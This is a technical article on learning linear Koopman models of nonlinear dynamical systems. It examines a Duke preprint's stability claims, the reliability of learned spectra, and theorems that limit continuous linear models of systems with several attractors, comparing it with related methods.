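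The equations learned from the Van der Pol circuit have a pair of modes that oscillate without decaying and one mode that decays without oscillating, the same pattern as in the hand-made limit cycle. Because the decaying eigenfunction is zero on the limit cycle, a map of its magnitude over all states shows the cycle's shape. Mauroy and Mezić explain that states with the same phase in the oscillating mode converge to the same motion on the cycle, so two circuits that start from such states end up in step.

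The team found this pattern again in the Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, where the phase gives the timing of future spikes.

### Why the magnitude of an eigenfunction can show stability

A Lyapunov function is a non-negative function of the state that never increases along the motion. For a pendulum with friction, the energy is one. Such functions can establish stability over a whole region instead of only near an equilibrium, but no general recipe exists for finding them. Eigenfunctions supply candidates. Writing φ̄ for the complex conjugate of φ, the product rule gives

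d|φ|²/dt = φ̄ (dφ/dt) + φ (dφ̄/dt) = (μ + μ̄)|φ|² = 2 Re(μ) |φ|²

The left side also equals 2|φ| times the rate of change of |φ|, so wherever φ isn't zero,

d|φ|/dt = Re(μ) |φ|

The imaginary part of μ doesn't affect the magnitude V = |φ|, which is never negative. If Re(μ) is negative, V shrinks toward zero, so motion that starts in a region where V ≤ c can't leave it. Moore and colleagues call the magnitudes of their learned decaying eigenfunctions neural Lyapunov functions.

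These functions also decrease at a known rate, unlike the energy. A swinging pendulum loses no energy at the moment it turns around, but with Re(μ) = −0.1, its V always falls at a rate of one tenth of its current value per second. V takes 46 seconds to fall from 1 to 0.01, whatever state the pendulum starts in.

### What else stability requires

The preprint states that a system is asymptotically stable if its data satisfy two conditions, V ≥ 0 and dV/dt ≤ 0. Asymptotic stability means that nearby motion stays near the attractor and eventually converges to it. The two conditions are too weak to establish this, because a function V that equals 0 everywhere, or 1 everywhere, satisfies both whatever the system does.

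Requiring a non-zero eigenfunction that decays is still not enough. Consider

dx₁/dt = −x₁

dx₂/dt = x₂

Here x₁ is an exact eigenfunction with eigenvalue −1, and |x₁| shrinks as a Lyapunov function should. But x₂ grows without limit, so the decay of |x₁| shows only that the motion approaches the line x₁ = 0.

Mauroy and Mezić add conditions that rule out such cases. The eigenfunction must be continuous on a closed, bounded region that the motion never leaves. Its zero set, the states where it equals zero, then attracts every trajectory in the region. Showing that an equilibrium is stable also requires enough eigenfunctions that their zero sets meet only at that point. In a system with n state variables, this typically takes n decaying eigenfunctions for an equilibrium and n − 1 for a limit cycle, counting a complex pair as two.

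The pendulum's oscillating pair and the Van der Pol circuit's single decaying mode are enough to isolate the state each system settles into. The neuron has four state variables, so isolating its limit cycle would typically take three decaying eigenfunctions, and the Duke model has only one. A single smooth function of four variables is usually zero on a three-dimensional surface. The learned function may correctly show that the neuron approaches a surface containing the limit cycle, but two more functions would be needed to show that it approaches the cycle within that surface.

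### The check on recorded motion

The team evaluated its functions along recorded trajectories of the pendulum, the neuron model and the magnetic pendulum, and found that they decayed exponentially toward zero. This is a real test because the encoder computes each value of V from data, whereas in the model's own forecasts V decays automatically because the equations contain a negative Re(μ). The test also excludes the two trivial functions, since neither would start at a positive value and shrink. The magnetic pendulum is the hardest case because its measurements contain noise.

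The team concludes from the pendulum's trajectories that the downward position is globally asymptotically stable. Taken literally, this is false, because a pendulum balanced exactly upright stays there. Mauroy and Mezić warn that their theorems don't apply to a region containing an unstable equilibrium, where the eigenfunctions stop being smooth. They advise excluding a small disc around that equilibrium.

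Recordings are unlikely to reveal this exception. The exact |φ| grows without limit near the upright position, because a pendulum released closer to upright takes longer to fall, but it grows very slowly. With the preprint's constants, moving the release point from 0.1 to 0.001 radians from upright delays the fall by about 1.5 seconds and raises |φ| by only 16 per cent. A network can flatten this rise and still fit every recording well. The exception is harmless here, since the slightest push sets the pendulum falling. In an unfamiliar system, however, the recordings might miss a second attractor.

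### Evidence from samples and proof for every state

The preprint describes its results as "empirical stability guarantees". They are empirical because the evidence comes from a finite number of trajectories. For example, if 300 independent test trajectories all pass, one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of trajectories from the same source would fail. This result doesn't apply to starting states outside the range that the researchers sampled, and it doesn't prove stability for every state inside that range.

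Approximation error is a further obstacle. The exact relation dV/dt = Re(μ)V holds only for exact eigenfunctions, and a learned one satisfies

dV/dt = Re(μ)V + ε(x)

where ε is an error that varies with the state. If Re(μ) = −0.1 and the error can be as large as 0.001, V must fall wherever it is above 0.01. Below that level the error can outweigh the decay, and V may rise. The most such a function can guarantee is that the motion reaches a small region around the attractor and stays there. Slow modes suffer most, because their decay is the easiest to outweigh.

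Deka, Valle and Tomlin (2022) ran into this problem with the Van der Pol oscillator in *Koopman-based Neural Lyapunov functions for general attractors*. Their network had 20 latent variables, which yielded 18 decaying eigenfunctions. They summed the squared magnitudes of these eigenfunctions, giving more weight to those they had estimated more accurately, but the total did not fall steadily along randomly sampled trajectories.

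They then searched for weights that satisfied the stability conditions at every sampled point. The conditions are linear inequalities in the weights, so a computer can handle them efficiently, and each new trajectory eliminates more unsuitable weights. The final function marked out a ring-shaped region around the limit cycle, and the trajectories they sampled inside it stayed inside.

Moore and colleagues present it as an advantage that their functions need no such refinement. Having one decaying mode instead of 18 leaves fewer errors to correct, and steady decay without adjustment is a good sign. But with either refinement or direct learning, the final evidence comes from sampled trajectories.

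A proof is possible when the equations are known and contain only polynomials. Deka and colleagues replace the neural networks with polynomials and have a computer search for a V such that −dV/dt is a sum of squares. A sum of squares is never negative, so the proof covers every state. The Duke team could have tried this on its Van der Pol and Duffing simulations, whose equations are polynomials, but not on the magnetic pendulum, for which there is only data.

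An inequality such as dV/dt ≤ −0.05V is enough to prove stability, so exact eigenfunctions aren't necessary. In *Data-to-Certificates (D2C)*, Vaidya (2026) uses this fact to learn a stability certificate directly from data, without a model of the motion. The method learns what Vaidya calls supereigenfunctions, which have to stay within an exponential envelope but don't have to follow an exponential exactly.

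### How the growth penalty affects the reading

Training penalises eigenvalues with positive real parts, so their absence from G partly reflects the penalty and is weak evidence that the real system is stable. The penalty is often reasonable, because noise, an inadequate model or difficulties in training can make a model unstable even when the real system is stable (Fan, Yi and colleagues, *Learning Stable Koopman Embeddings for Identification and Control*, 2024). *Learning Stable Models for Prediction and Control* (2020) also proves that a stable equilibrium requires a linear model without growing modes. But the absence of growing modes doesn't establish that the system is stable, because the model may describe the system badly. The evidence for stability therefore has to come from the recorded trajectories.

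The penalty doesn't affect clearly decaying modes, but it can affect limit cycles, where the correct real part is zero. Training seldom reaches exactly zero, and the penalty discourages only positive errors, so the learned oscillation is more likely to decay slightly than to grow. With a real part of −0.001 per second, the latent oscillation hardly changes over a 20-second forecast but loses 63 per cent of its amplitude over 1,000 seconds. A real part this close to zero doesn't show whether the circuit's oscillation continues for ever or dies out very slowly.

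### Building stability into the model

Some methods replace the penalty with a form of matrix that can't have growing modes. Dadwal, in *Provably Stable Neural Dynamics via Koopman Operator Certificates*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, introduces a model called Koopman-Stable Neural Dynamics, in which

G = −S + A

S is symmetric and positive definite, so z·Sz is positive for every non-zero z. A is skew-symmetric, meaning that entries on opposite sides of the diagonal have opposite signs, and this makes z·Az zero for every z. The squared length of the latent vector then changes at the rate

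d‖z‖²/dt = 2 z·Gz = −2 z·Sz

which is negative unless z = 0. The illustration at the start of this section has this form. S holds the decay rates 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and A holds the −3 and the 3 that produce the rotation. However training sets the entries, ‖z‖² is a Lyapunov function for the latent equations, and nobody has to check it afterwards.

This guarantee applies to the latent variables. To extend it to the measured quantities, Dadwal requires the encoder and decoder to be bi-Lipschitz, meaning they can't stretch or shrink distances by more than fixed factors. Otherwise the latent vector could be almost zero while the decoded pendulum was still swinging widely. Under this condition, Dadwal proves "practical input-to-state stability", which means the state ends up within some distance of its target that depends on the size of the disturbances. The Duke preprint places no such condition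 on its encoder and decoder.

The paper also proves a theorem that characterises when a strictly stable model can't represent a system exactly. For example, such a model can't exactly represent the limit cycle of a Van der Pol circuit, because the circuit keeps oscillating, while the decoder can return only a single state once every latent variable has decayed to zero. The Duke penalty suits this case better because it allows eigenvalues with real parts of zero.

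*∂CBDs* (2026) nevertheless applies strict stability to the Van der Pol oscillator. Its model updates the latent variables in discrete steps, and the form of the matrix keeps every eigenvalue strictly inside the unit circle, so each mode shrinks at every step. The paper states that this certifies the stability of the latent equations, not of the trajectories. Forecasts can look right for a long time if an eigenvalue is close enough to the circle, but the latent oscillation must eventually decay to zero.

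Fan and colleagues identify the systems for which strict stability is appropriate. They prove that if an exact linear model has only decaying modes, and its encoder preserves enough information about small differences between states, the original system is contracting, meaning that any two of its trajectories converge. Under some further assumptions, every contracting system also has such a model. A clock isn't contracting, because two clocks that start out of step stay out of step. Systems with more than one equilibrium aren't contracting either, such as a pendulum that can balance upright as well as hang down, or a ball that can rest in either of two valleys.

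In *Learning Neural Koopman Operators with Dissipativity Guarantees* (2025), Xu, Sivaranjani and Gupta first fit an ordinary Koopman network without constraints. They then change its parameters as little as possible to make it strictly dissipative, which roughly means that it can't store more energy than it receives. They assume the real system is already known to be dissipative.

All these constructions guarantee a stable model whatever the data, so they don't test whether the recorded system is stable. Dadwal's four benchmarks include an unstable node, which is an equilibrium that pushes nearby states away, and the chaotic Lorenz system. The certified model kept its predictions bounded on all four, while unconstrained models diverged. This is valuable for forecasting, but the Duke team's check on recorded trajectories reveals more about whether an unfamiliar machine is stable.

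### Are the learned eigenvalues genuine?

A matrix has eigenvalues even if it was fitted to the wrong functions. The spectrum of a Koopman operator is the set of its eigenvalues, together with any continuous range of frequencies. Coote and Colbrook (2026), in *Residual-Guided Dictionary Learning for Spectrally Accurate Koopman Approximation*, describe Koopman spectra as "easy to compute and hard to trust". They warn that a model can predict the next step accurately and still have eigenvalues that correspond to nothing in the real system.

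Conradie, Boullé and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Koopman Operator Learning*, trace the errors to three sources: finite and noisy data, imperfect computer arithmetic, and the use of a finite list of functions, which is almost never closed under the dynamics. More data reduces errors from the first source but not the third.

The standard check on a candidate eigenfunction is the residual, a ratio that Sakata and colleagues use in training. It measures how far the eigenfunction departs, over one time step, from simple multiplication by its eigenvalue λ. The residual also indicates how long a mode remains useful, because the error grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. With steps of 0.05 seconds, a residual of 0.001 per step allows an error of about 10 per cent of the mode's initial size after five seconds.

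With short time steps, even an inaccurate eigenvalue can pass the test. Over 0.05 seconds, the eigenvalues −0.1 and −0.2 correspond to factors of 0.995 and 0.990, so a residual of 0.01 is too large to distinguish the two decay rates. Coote and Colbrook add that a small residual ensures λ is close to the true spectrum only for normal operators, whose eigenfunctions are at right angles to one another in a mathematical sense. Systems with friction generally aren't normal, so their residuals need more cautious interpretation.

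Training on residuals also seems to improve forecasts. In tests by Sakata and colleagues, it gave a lower median forecast error than training on latent prediction for all six chaotic systems and every number of latent variables. The Duke loss has related terms, but they measure absolute errors, and the preprint reports no residual for individual modes. The plots of V along recorded trajectories are an informal version of the test for the decaying modes. The team could compute the full version from its existing recordings without further training.

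In *Adversarial Dynamical Systems Reveal Limits and Rules for Trustworthy Data-Driven Learning*, Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko show that such checks are useful in practice, using monthly satellite data of Arctic sea ice from 1979 to 2021. A standard fit produced many spurious eigenvalues, and the researchers used error bounds to identify 17 reliable ones. Some of these belonged to slowly decaying modes, with an average decay time of 233 months, which the researchers link to the long-term loss of ice. Forecasts based on the verified modes were more accurate than those of the deep-learning system IceNet at lead times over one month.

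The same paper proves that for certain broad classes of system, including smooth, invertible rules on an interval, no algorithm converges to the correct spectrum for every member as its data increase. Algorithms that use randomness can't do this with a probability above 50 per cent. The proofs use systems that match the data an algorithm has received so far but have a different spectrum. Better measurements wouldn't remove the problem. *Convergent Methods for Koopman Operators on Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) proves similar limits for another space of functions, even when the algorithm has exact information.

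Reliable learning is possible under extra assumptions. Colbrook and colleagues give an algorithm with error bounds for systems that preserve volume in the state space, as frictionless ones do, if we know an upper bound on how far apart the rule can move nearby states in one step. Without these assumptions, an algorithm has to take several limits in a fixed order, such as letting the data grow indefinitely for a given list of functions and only then lengthening the list. *An Introductory Guide to Koopman Learning* (2025) notes that these limits generally can't be swapped, so increasing the data and the size of the model together may not work.

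A method like Duke's looks for exact eigenvalues, which are even harder to establish. Even for smooth, volume-preserving systems on a torus, no algorithm with a single limit can always determine whether there is any eigenvalue besides the trivial one for constant functions. Colbrook and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why autoencoders with linear latent dynamics are difficult to train.

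These theorems concern the worst case and don't imply that the Duke eigenvalues are wrong. The pendulum and the Van der Pol circuit are favourable cases. According to Mauroy and Mezić, the spectrum for ordinary attracting equilibria and limit cycles consists only of separate eigenvalues in a well-chosen space of functions. The equations of the simulated systems also provide correct values for comparison. Nobody has such values for the laboratory magnetic pendulum, so a residual for each of its six modes would be especially useful.

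## Whether one linear model can describe several resting states

Linear equations have either one isolated equilibrium or a continuous set of them, but Moore and colleagues used linear equations to model three systems that can come to rest in more than one place: the Duffing oscillator (the ball in two valleys), the mass on a spring near a magnet, and the magnetic pendulum. Each model used six latent variables. The sample forecasts ended at the correct resting points, and those for the mass included both of its resting points.

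The models rely on a static mode, whose eigenvalue is almost zero. The mode's value hardly changes during a forecast, so it can label the valley where the ball will end up, for instance −1 for the left and 1 for the right. The decoder needs this label because the ball's remaining oscillation looks the same in either valley.

The Duffing model's other five modes are two oscillating pairs, with different frequencies and decay rates, and one mode that decays without oscillating. All five may describe motion within a valley. The equations give eigenvalues of −0.25 ± 1.39i for small oscillations there. Multiplying the two corresponding eigenfunctions by themselves and by each other gives three more, with eigenvalues −0.5 ± 2.78i and −0.5. These five eigenvalues would match the learned pattern, but the preprint's text doesn't give the learned values.

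The static eigenfunction, plotted over position and speed, divided the plane into two regions that spiral around each other, as the true basins of attraction do. Moore and colleagues note that earlier Koopman methods had mapped these basins only in small regions, without the spiral. For the mass near the magnet, the static mode showed two basins of very unequal size. For the magnetic pendulum, a recorded trajectory stayed inside the basin that the static mode had marked out.

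The team sees it as an advantage that the basins emerge as a continuous function of the measured variables, but this continuity also makes an exact basin label impossible.

### Why an exact label cannot be continuous

Suppose s is a continuous function of the state and is exactly static, meaning its value never changes along a trajectory. Every ball in the left basin approaches rest at x = −1, so by continuity s must approach its value there. Since s never changes along the way, it must equal that value, a, throughout the left basin. By the same reasoning, it equals a single number, b, throughout the right basin. States from both basins lie arbitrarily close to the hilltop, so by continuity s at the hilltop must equal both a and b. Therefore a = b, and s can't be used to distinguish the two valleys.

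The other modes can't distinguish the two resting states either. Nothing moves at an equilibrium, so dφ/dt = 0. Since dφ/dt also equals μφ, φ must be zero unless μ is zero. Every eigenfunction that isn't static is therefore zero on both valley floors. An exact, continuous encoder would give the same latent variables for a ball at rest on the left as for one at rest on the right, and the decoder could return only one state for both. If both cases were equally common, the state with the smallest average squared error would be x = 0, the top of the hill.

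The same objection applies to the nested limit cycles, although their three-variable model follows the same pattern as the Van der Pol circuit's and has no separate static mode. When a pair of latent variables oscillates without decaying, its amplitude is constant, so a small amplitude could represent the inner cycle and a large one the outer. The amplitude is then a continuous static function, so the same argument applies to it.

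An example with one variable shows that the difficulty is confined to the boundary. Liu and colleagues consider

dx/dt = x − x³

which describes a ball in the double well with so much friction that it creeps downhill without oscillating. Away from the hilltop, the variable y = 1/x² − 1 satisfies dy/dt = −2y. This is the formula that gave the distance from the limit cycle in the hand-made example. It has the same value for x and −x, so recovering the position also requires a label s, equal to 1 on the right and −1 on the left, with ds/dt = 0. Then

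x = s / √(1 + y)

The two linear equations are exact for every starting position except x = 0, where y is infinite and s jumps from −1 to 1.

### The general theorem

Liu and colleagues prove the result for a much larger class of systems. They use the term omega-limit set for the states to which a trajectory keeps returning arbitrarily closely as time goes on, such as a resting point or a limit cycle. Their theorem has these conditions:

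- The region under study is connected, meaning that a path within it links any two states, and no trajectory leaves it.
- Every trajectory stays bounded and doesn't approach a missing edge of the region.
- The number of omega-limit sets is finite or at most countable, so that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Any continuous function that turns the motion into linear motion then maps all the omega-limit sets to the same set. If the system has more than one omega-limit set, no continuous linear description can keep all its states distinct.

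The proof relies on the basins of a linear system being closed, which means that if a series of starting states all lead to one limit set, the state they converge to leads there too. Basins in a nonlinear system need not be closed. Balls released ever closer to the hilltop on its right side all end in the right valley, but a ball placed exactly on the hilltop stays there. A continuous function turns a connected region into a connected image. If the limit sets had different images, the closed basins would split this connected image into a countable number of separate closed pieces, which a theorem Sierpiński published in 1918 rules out.

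Liu and colleagues use the Duffing oscillator as one of their examples, with the same equation and friction as the Duke simulations. The theorem's conditions also hold for the mass near the magnet, because friction and the spring keep its motion bounded, and presumably for the magnetic pendulum. The Duke preprint doesn't cite the theorem, although a preliminary version had appeared in 2023.

Strictly speaking, the theorem also covers the ordinary pendulum, because of its upright equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues apply it to the Van der Pol circuit, which has an unstable equilibrium inside its limit cycle. For these two systems, it is enough to leave out the unstable equilibrium and any trajectories that run into it, because that leaves a single basin. For the Duffing oscillator, leaving out the hilltop and the trajectories that run into it leaves two basins, and a model of the whole system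 has to cover both.

Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to models learned from data. Let xₗ be a sampled state and xₗ⁺ the state one sampling interval τ later. A function F fits N such pairs perfectly if some matrix A satisfies

F(xₗ⁺) = e^(Aτ) F(xₗ) for l = 1, …, N

A continuous F that gives two limit sets different values will fail to fit some finite number of samples if the sampling interval is short enough and the samples eventually fill the whole region. The researchers point out that this affects the usual algorithms, which build F from polynomials or neural networks, when the goal is zero error.

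This extension applies to one fixed function and a perfect fit. With a finite set of recordings, a network can still fit perfectly if its label changes from −1 to 1 in a gap between the samples, and more data only makes that change steeper. The theorem also does not specify how large the error of an imperfect fit must be. Liu and colleagues leave the effect on approximation error to future work.

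### Several equilibria without several attractors

Arathoon and Kvalheim (2023), in *Koopman Embedding and Super-Linearization Counterexamples with Isolated Equilibria*, showed that a system with more than one isolated equilibrium can have a finite linear description, even when the list of functions includes the state variables. Many researchers had believed that no such system could have a finite linear description, and Brunton and colleagues had claimed this in 2016 for lists that include the state variables.

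A turning globe shows how linear equations can describe a system with several equilibria. *Linearizability of Flows by Embeddings* (Kvalheim and Arathoon, 2023) considers a sphere whose points circle its axis at constant speed. Their motion obeys linear equations in three coordinates, and only the two poles stay still. Height above the equator varies continuously over the sphere but doesn't change as a point moves. It can have different values at the two poles because neither pole attracts other points, which all stay on their own circles of latitude. The theorem doesn't apply because each of these circles is a limit set, and there are uncountably many of them.

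Arathoon and Kvalheim's counterexample is a system on an ordinary plane. They start from linear equations in three variables:

dx/dt = y

dy/dt = x

dz/dt = 0

Each horizontal plane contains the same flow, with an unstable equilibrium at its centre, so the equilibria form a vertical line. A smooth surface in this space can be made from three quarters of the plane z = 0, three quarters of the plane z = 1 and a curved sheet that joins them. The surface consists of whole trajectories, so motion that starts on it stays on it, and it crosses the line of equilibria at only two points. It can be flattened into a plane with two isolated equilibria and an exact linear description. The static function is z, which equals 0 at one equilibrium and 1 at the other.

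The short argument fails for this system because almost every trajectory runs off to infinity instead of settling down. No basin exists on which z would have to be constant, so z can change gradually from one trajectory to the next across the joining sheet. The two mathematicians also construct systems with any finite number of equilibria in which the list of functions includes the state variables. For two equilibria, their construction uses a 20-dimensional linear system.

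This doesn't make an exact linear model of the double well possible. Arathoon and Kvalheim caution that a system with several stable equilibria still has no such model. They also note that no linear system has a trajectory from one equilibrium to another, whereas a ball nudged off the hilltop rolls down to a valley floor.

Each valley can have its own exact linear description. Kvalheim and Arathoon prove that the basin of an attractor has a continuous linear description if and only if two conditions hold. The motion on the attractor itself must have such a description, and it must be possible to match every state in the basin, continuously, with a state on the attractor whose motion it eventually joins. A resting point meets both conditions because it is a single state. But the latent variables must then grow without limit near the edge of the basin, as y does near x = 0. Two such descriptions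 can't join at the boundary, so a connected system has no continuous linear description if it has an attractor whose basin isn't the whole space.

### What an approximate label can do

The Duke model is approximate and runs for a finite time, so its label can change steeply but continuously at the boundary between starting states that lead to different resting states. The error may then affect only a few starting states.

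The creeping ball shows how this works. Replace the jump in s with a smooth function of the starting position, x/√(x² + 0.01²), and keep everything else. The ball always ends up at 1 if it starts to the right of the hilltop, but the model's resting point depends on the label:

| Starting position | Label s | Predicted resting point | True resting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 1 |
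| 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |

For about 2 per cent of starting positions spread evenly between −1 and 1, the model predicts a resting point that is off by more than 0.1. A nonlinear decoder can reduce this share, for example by returning almost exactly 1 for any label above 0.2. But if the encoder and decoder are both continuous, the model must still predict each point between −1 and 1 as the resting point for some starting position, including points where no ball can rest.

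Continuity alone doesn't rule out a linear model over a fixed time, because the real ball's position after 25 seconds is also a continuous function of its starting state. In the Duffing oscillator, the distance from the basin boundary grows roughly as e^(0.78t) while the ball is near the hilltop. After 25 seconds, only balls that started within a few billionths of the boundary are still near the hilltop. This strip of starting states keeps narrowing, whereas the corresponding strip in a linear model with a static label stays the same width.

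Training favours a narrow strip because both latent terms of the loss penalise changes in the encoder's label. The label changes as the ball rolls away from the boundary within the strip, but it is constant outside the strip and incurs no penalty there.

A theorem in Shah and Cortés (2026), in *Learning the Omega-Limit Partition from Approximate Koopman Invariants*, supports the idea that approximate labels can work. For each basin i, consider the function that is 1 inside the basin and 0 outside. Suppose that a continuous function approximates it with a root-mean-square error of δᵢ. The share of states for which any of these approximations is off by more than η is then at most

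(δ₁² + δ₂² + …) / η²

If η is below one half, the approximate functions distinguish the basins in all but some states. With two basins, errors of 0.05 and η = 0.4, those states make up at most about 3 per cent of the total. The functions must also stay nearly constant over one time step, which they do if the approximation is good enough.

Long forecasts are harder to justify because the Duke team describes the static eigenvalue as negligible, not exactly zero. If it is slightly negative, the valley label fades over a long forecast, as a learned limit cycle's oscillation does. Forecasts for the two valleys then drift toward the same latent values, and so toward the same position, even though a real ball would stay where it is.

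In *Learning Global Linear Representations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, Breunung and Kogelbauer (2024) also model systems with coexisting steady states, but they choose the linear equations by hand and train networks only to convert between the original and linear variables. Their linear systems need at most one more variable than the original, and they require the two descriptions to match "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions at a boundary. They also derive an upper bound on the forecast error. This bound stays finite for all time if the linear motion is bounded, but it increases with the steepness of the network that converts back to the original variables. A steep network can therefore separate the steady states more sharply, but it also amplifies errors in the linear variables.

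### Do past measurements get around the theorem?

For the Duffing oscillator, the Duke encoder takes a window of 21 states as input. The theorem doesn't mention such windows, but it still covers them because its definition of a linear description allows any continuous function of the state.

In a noise-free simulation, the rule of motion determines the whole window from its oldest state, and the window varies continuously with that state. Encoding the window therefore, in effect, applies a continuous function to the oldest state. If the latent equations were exactly linear, the theorem would apply to this function, so a window with 21 copies of the left resting state would have the same latent variables as a window with 21 copies of the right one.

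Measurement noise changes this slightly, because a noisy window no longer depends only on its oldest state. An exact linear description is impossible in that case, but the window reduces the effect of noise, so it can make an approximate label more accurate.

The theorem does not apply to an encoder with a jump. Liu and colleagues construct one for one-variable systems with any finite number of equilibria, provided that solutions exist for all past and future times. It divides the line at the equilibria, gives each interval its own number v, and sets u to v times the time measured along the trajectory. Then du/dt = v and dv/dt = 0. These equations are linear and exact, but almost all the information about the original motion is in the encoder. Standard neural networks compute continuous functions, so they can only approximate such a jump with a steep slope.

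### One model for each basin

Shah and Cortés avoid modeling across basin boundaries by fitting a separate linear model in each basin. A trajectory never leaves its basin, so the starting state determines which model to use for the whole forecast. Their algorithm, OPAL, finds the basins from unlabeled pairs of successive states. It looks for combinations of dictionary functions whose values barely change in one time step, similar to the Duke static mode. It then groups states where these combinations have similar values, and merges groups if the recorded motion often passes from one to another. Finally, it sets aside the states closest to the remaining boundaries.

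They tested this on the Duffing oscillator with the same friction as in the Duke study, using 500 recordings of five seconds each. For the forecasts they used extended dynamic mode decomposition with 100 Gaussian bumps and polynomials up to degree six. The comparison model used the same dictionary but covered both basins. They repeated the test on an oscillator with two attracting limit cycles. The table gives mean relative errors for starting states that OPAL had assigned to the correct basin:

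| System | Model | Error after 50 steps (2.5 s) | Error after 300 steps (15 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duffing oscillator | One per basin | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Duffing oscillator | One per basin, boundary states kept | diverged | diverged (24 of 50 forecasts) |
| Duffing oscillator | Single global model | 10.0% | 25.5% |
| Two limit cycles | One per basin | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Two limit cycles | One per basin, boundary states kept | 1.9% | 0.6% |
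| Two limit cycles | Single global model | 7.1% | 11.8% |

As the ball settles, the regional models' error falls while the global model's error rises. Shah and Cortés attribute the global model's large final error to fitting different long-term behaviours at once, the failure expected from the short argument.

The second row shows that the regional approach is sensitive to small classification errors. Without the safety margin, OPAL classified 99.86 per cent of the validation states correctly. But the 0.14 per cent of misclassified data gave one regional model a growing mode, and 24 of the 50 forecasts diverged even though their starting states were in the right basin. Setting aside 1.8 per cent of the training data solved the problem, and OPAL then correctly classified every state it kept. However, it offers no forecast for states near the boundary, where the outcome is hardest to predict.

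Shah and Cortés neither test nor cite the Duke model, so these results don't measure how well it works. Their global model uses a fixed dictionary instead of a neural encoder and decoder, doesn't use past measurements, and doesn't penalise growing modes. They also fitted it to only 50,000 pairs of states, far fewer than the Duke team recorded. The divergence in particular may have little bearing on the Duke model, whose training penalises the kind of mode that caused it.

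### Sparse codes as basin labels

*Sparse Koopman Autoencoders Identify Local Dynamical Regimes in Multibasin Systems* keeps a single matrix but lets different basins use different latent variables. The networks have 256 latent variables, and the encoder sets many of them to exactly zero for any given state. Which variables are non-zero determines which columns of the matrix and the decoder contribute to the forecast. This pattern can also act as a label for the basin, although training uses no basin labels. The zeros come from either shrinkage steps in the encoder or ReLU, an activation function that turns negative values into zero. A penalty on the size of the latent variables encourages more zeros.

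The forecasts also use periodic re-encoding, which *Course Correcting Koopman Representations* introduced. After a fixed number of steps, usually ten here, the model decodes its prediction and encodes the result again. The set of active variables can change each time it re-encodes.

The tests covered 15 artificial two-variable systems, each with three to eight basins, and 10 chaotic systems. Each model was trained 15 times on each system. On the systems with several basins, the five sparse models had mean squared errors of 0.09 to 0.13 over 1,000 steps, compared with 2.91 for an ordinary dense network. The gap was much smaller on the chaotic systems, where the sparse models had errors of 1.27 to 1.60 over 4,000 steps and the dense network had 1.97. A simple polynomial model with re-encoding beat every sparse network on five of the ten chaotic systems.

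The active variables often corresponded to basins. For states deep inside a basin, the groups of active variables matched the basins one to one in 175 of 225 runs with the main sparse encoder, and in none with the dense network. They did not match in any of the 15 runs on a version of the Duffing oscillator with three valleys. Near the boundaries, the active variables do not reliably identify the basin, as expected, because these encoders are continuous too.

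Sparsity accounts for less of the improvement in forecasts than the headline comparison suggests. The dense network used a smooth activation function. Switching its hidden layers to ReLU, while keeping its latent variables dense, cut the error over 1,000 steps from 2.91 to 0.229. Using a sparse code roughly halved the remaining error. The size penalty made a statistically significant difference in only one of the 15 systems.

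Re-encoding and the length of the training recordings also matter a great deal. The next table gives mean squared errors from five training runs per system, averaged over the 15 systems with several basins:

| Latent code | Training window | Re-encoding | 100 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 9 states | yes | 0.031 | 0.080 | 0.092 |
| Sparse | 9 states | no | 16.3 | 46.8 | 25.3 |
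| Sparse | 64 states | yes | 0.022 | 0.065 | 0.078 |
| Sparse | 64 states | no | 0.023 | 1.23 | 14.4 |
| Dense | 9 states | yes | 0.67 | 2.53 | 2.82 |
| Dense | 9 states | no | 21.6 | 99.7 | 75.1 |
| Dense | 64 states | yes | 0.19 | 0.96 | 1.49 |
| Dense | 64 states | no | 0.20 | 2.69 | 71.2 |

The rows without re-encoding are forecasts by a single linear model, as in the Duke method. With the longer training window, the sparse version was as accurate as the version with re-encoding over 100 steps, but far worse over 500 and 1,000. So a linear model of several basins can forecast well for about the length of its training window and still fail later. The Duke team's validation forecasts for its three systems with several resting points were only 10 to 25 per cent longer than its training forecasts, so they wouldn't reveal such a failure.

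This comparison is only suggestive, because the paper neither tests nor cites the Duke model. Its dense network has 256 latent variables, compared with six in Duke's. Unlike Duke's, it uses a linear decoder, no past measurements and no growth penalty. It was also trained on stretches of motion much shorter than Duke's training forecasts.

Re-encoding helps because it makes the whole forecasting procedure nonlinear, so the theorem no longer applies to it. A nonlinear procedure can have several separate resting points, each attracting nearby predictions. If a forecast reaches the right valley with a label of 0.9 instead of 1, re-encoding the predicted state can correct the label, whereas a purely linear forecast keeps the error to the end. The Duke team could try this with its existing networks by filling the encoder's window with recent predictions. The forecast would then no longer come from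 one set of linear equations, although the matrix and its eigenvalues would stay the same.

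## Learned coordinates compared with written-out physical laws

Chen told Duke Pratt School of Engineering that the new models stand out for their interpretability as well as their accuracy, because scientists can connect a compact linear model to existing theories. "Interpretable" has at least three meanings here. A model may have few enough equations for a person to examine, its parts may have a known mathematical role, or it may be a formula in measurable quantities, such as position and speed.

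The Duke team's main models have few equations, between three and 14 where the preprint gives the number. Their modes have known mathematical roles, such as decaying at a fixed rate. But the models don't provide a formula in measurable quantities, because a neural network converts the measurements into the variables that the equations use.

Chung, Mohan and colleagues (2026) say in *Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy* that an interpretable model should have variables that correspond to meaningful properties of the system and explicit equations that describe how those variables change. Duke's linear equations are explicit, but most of their variables have no direct physical meaning.

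### Two descriptions of the same ball

The Duffing oscillator, the ball in two valleys, shows what difference this makes. Its equation is

x″ = x − 0.5x′ − x³

where x′ is the speed and x″ the acceleration. A researcher who uses a formula-finding method hopes to recover this line from recordings. The Duke method instead produces six linear equations, an encoder and a decoder.

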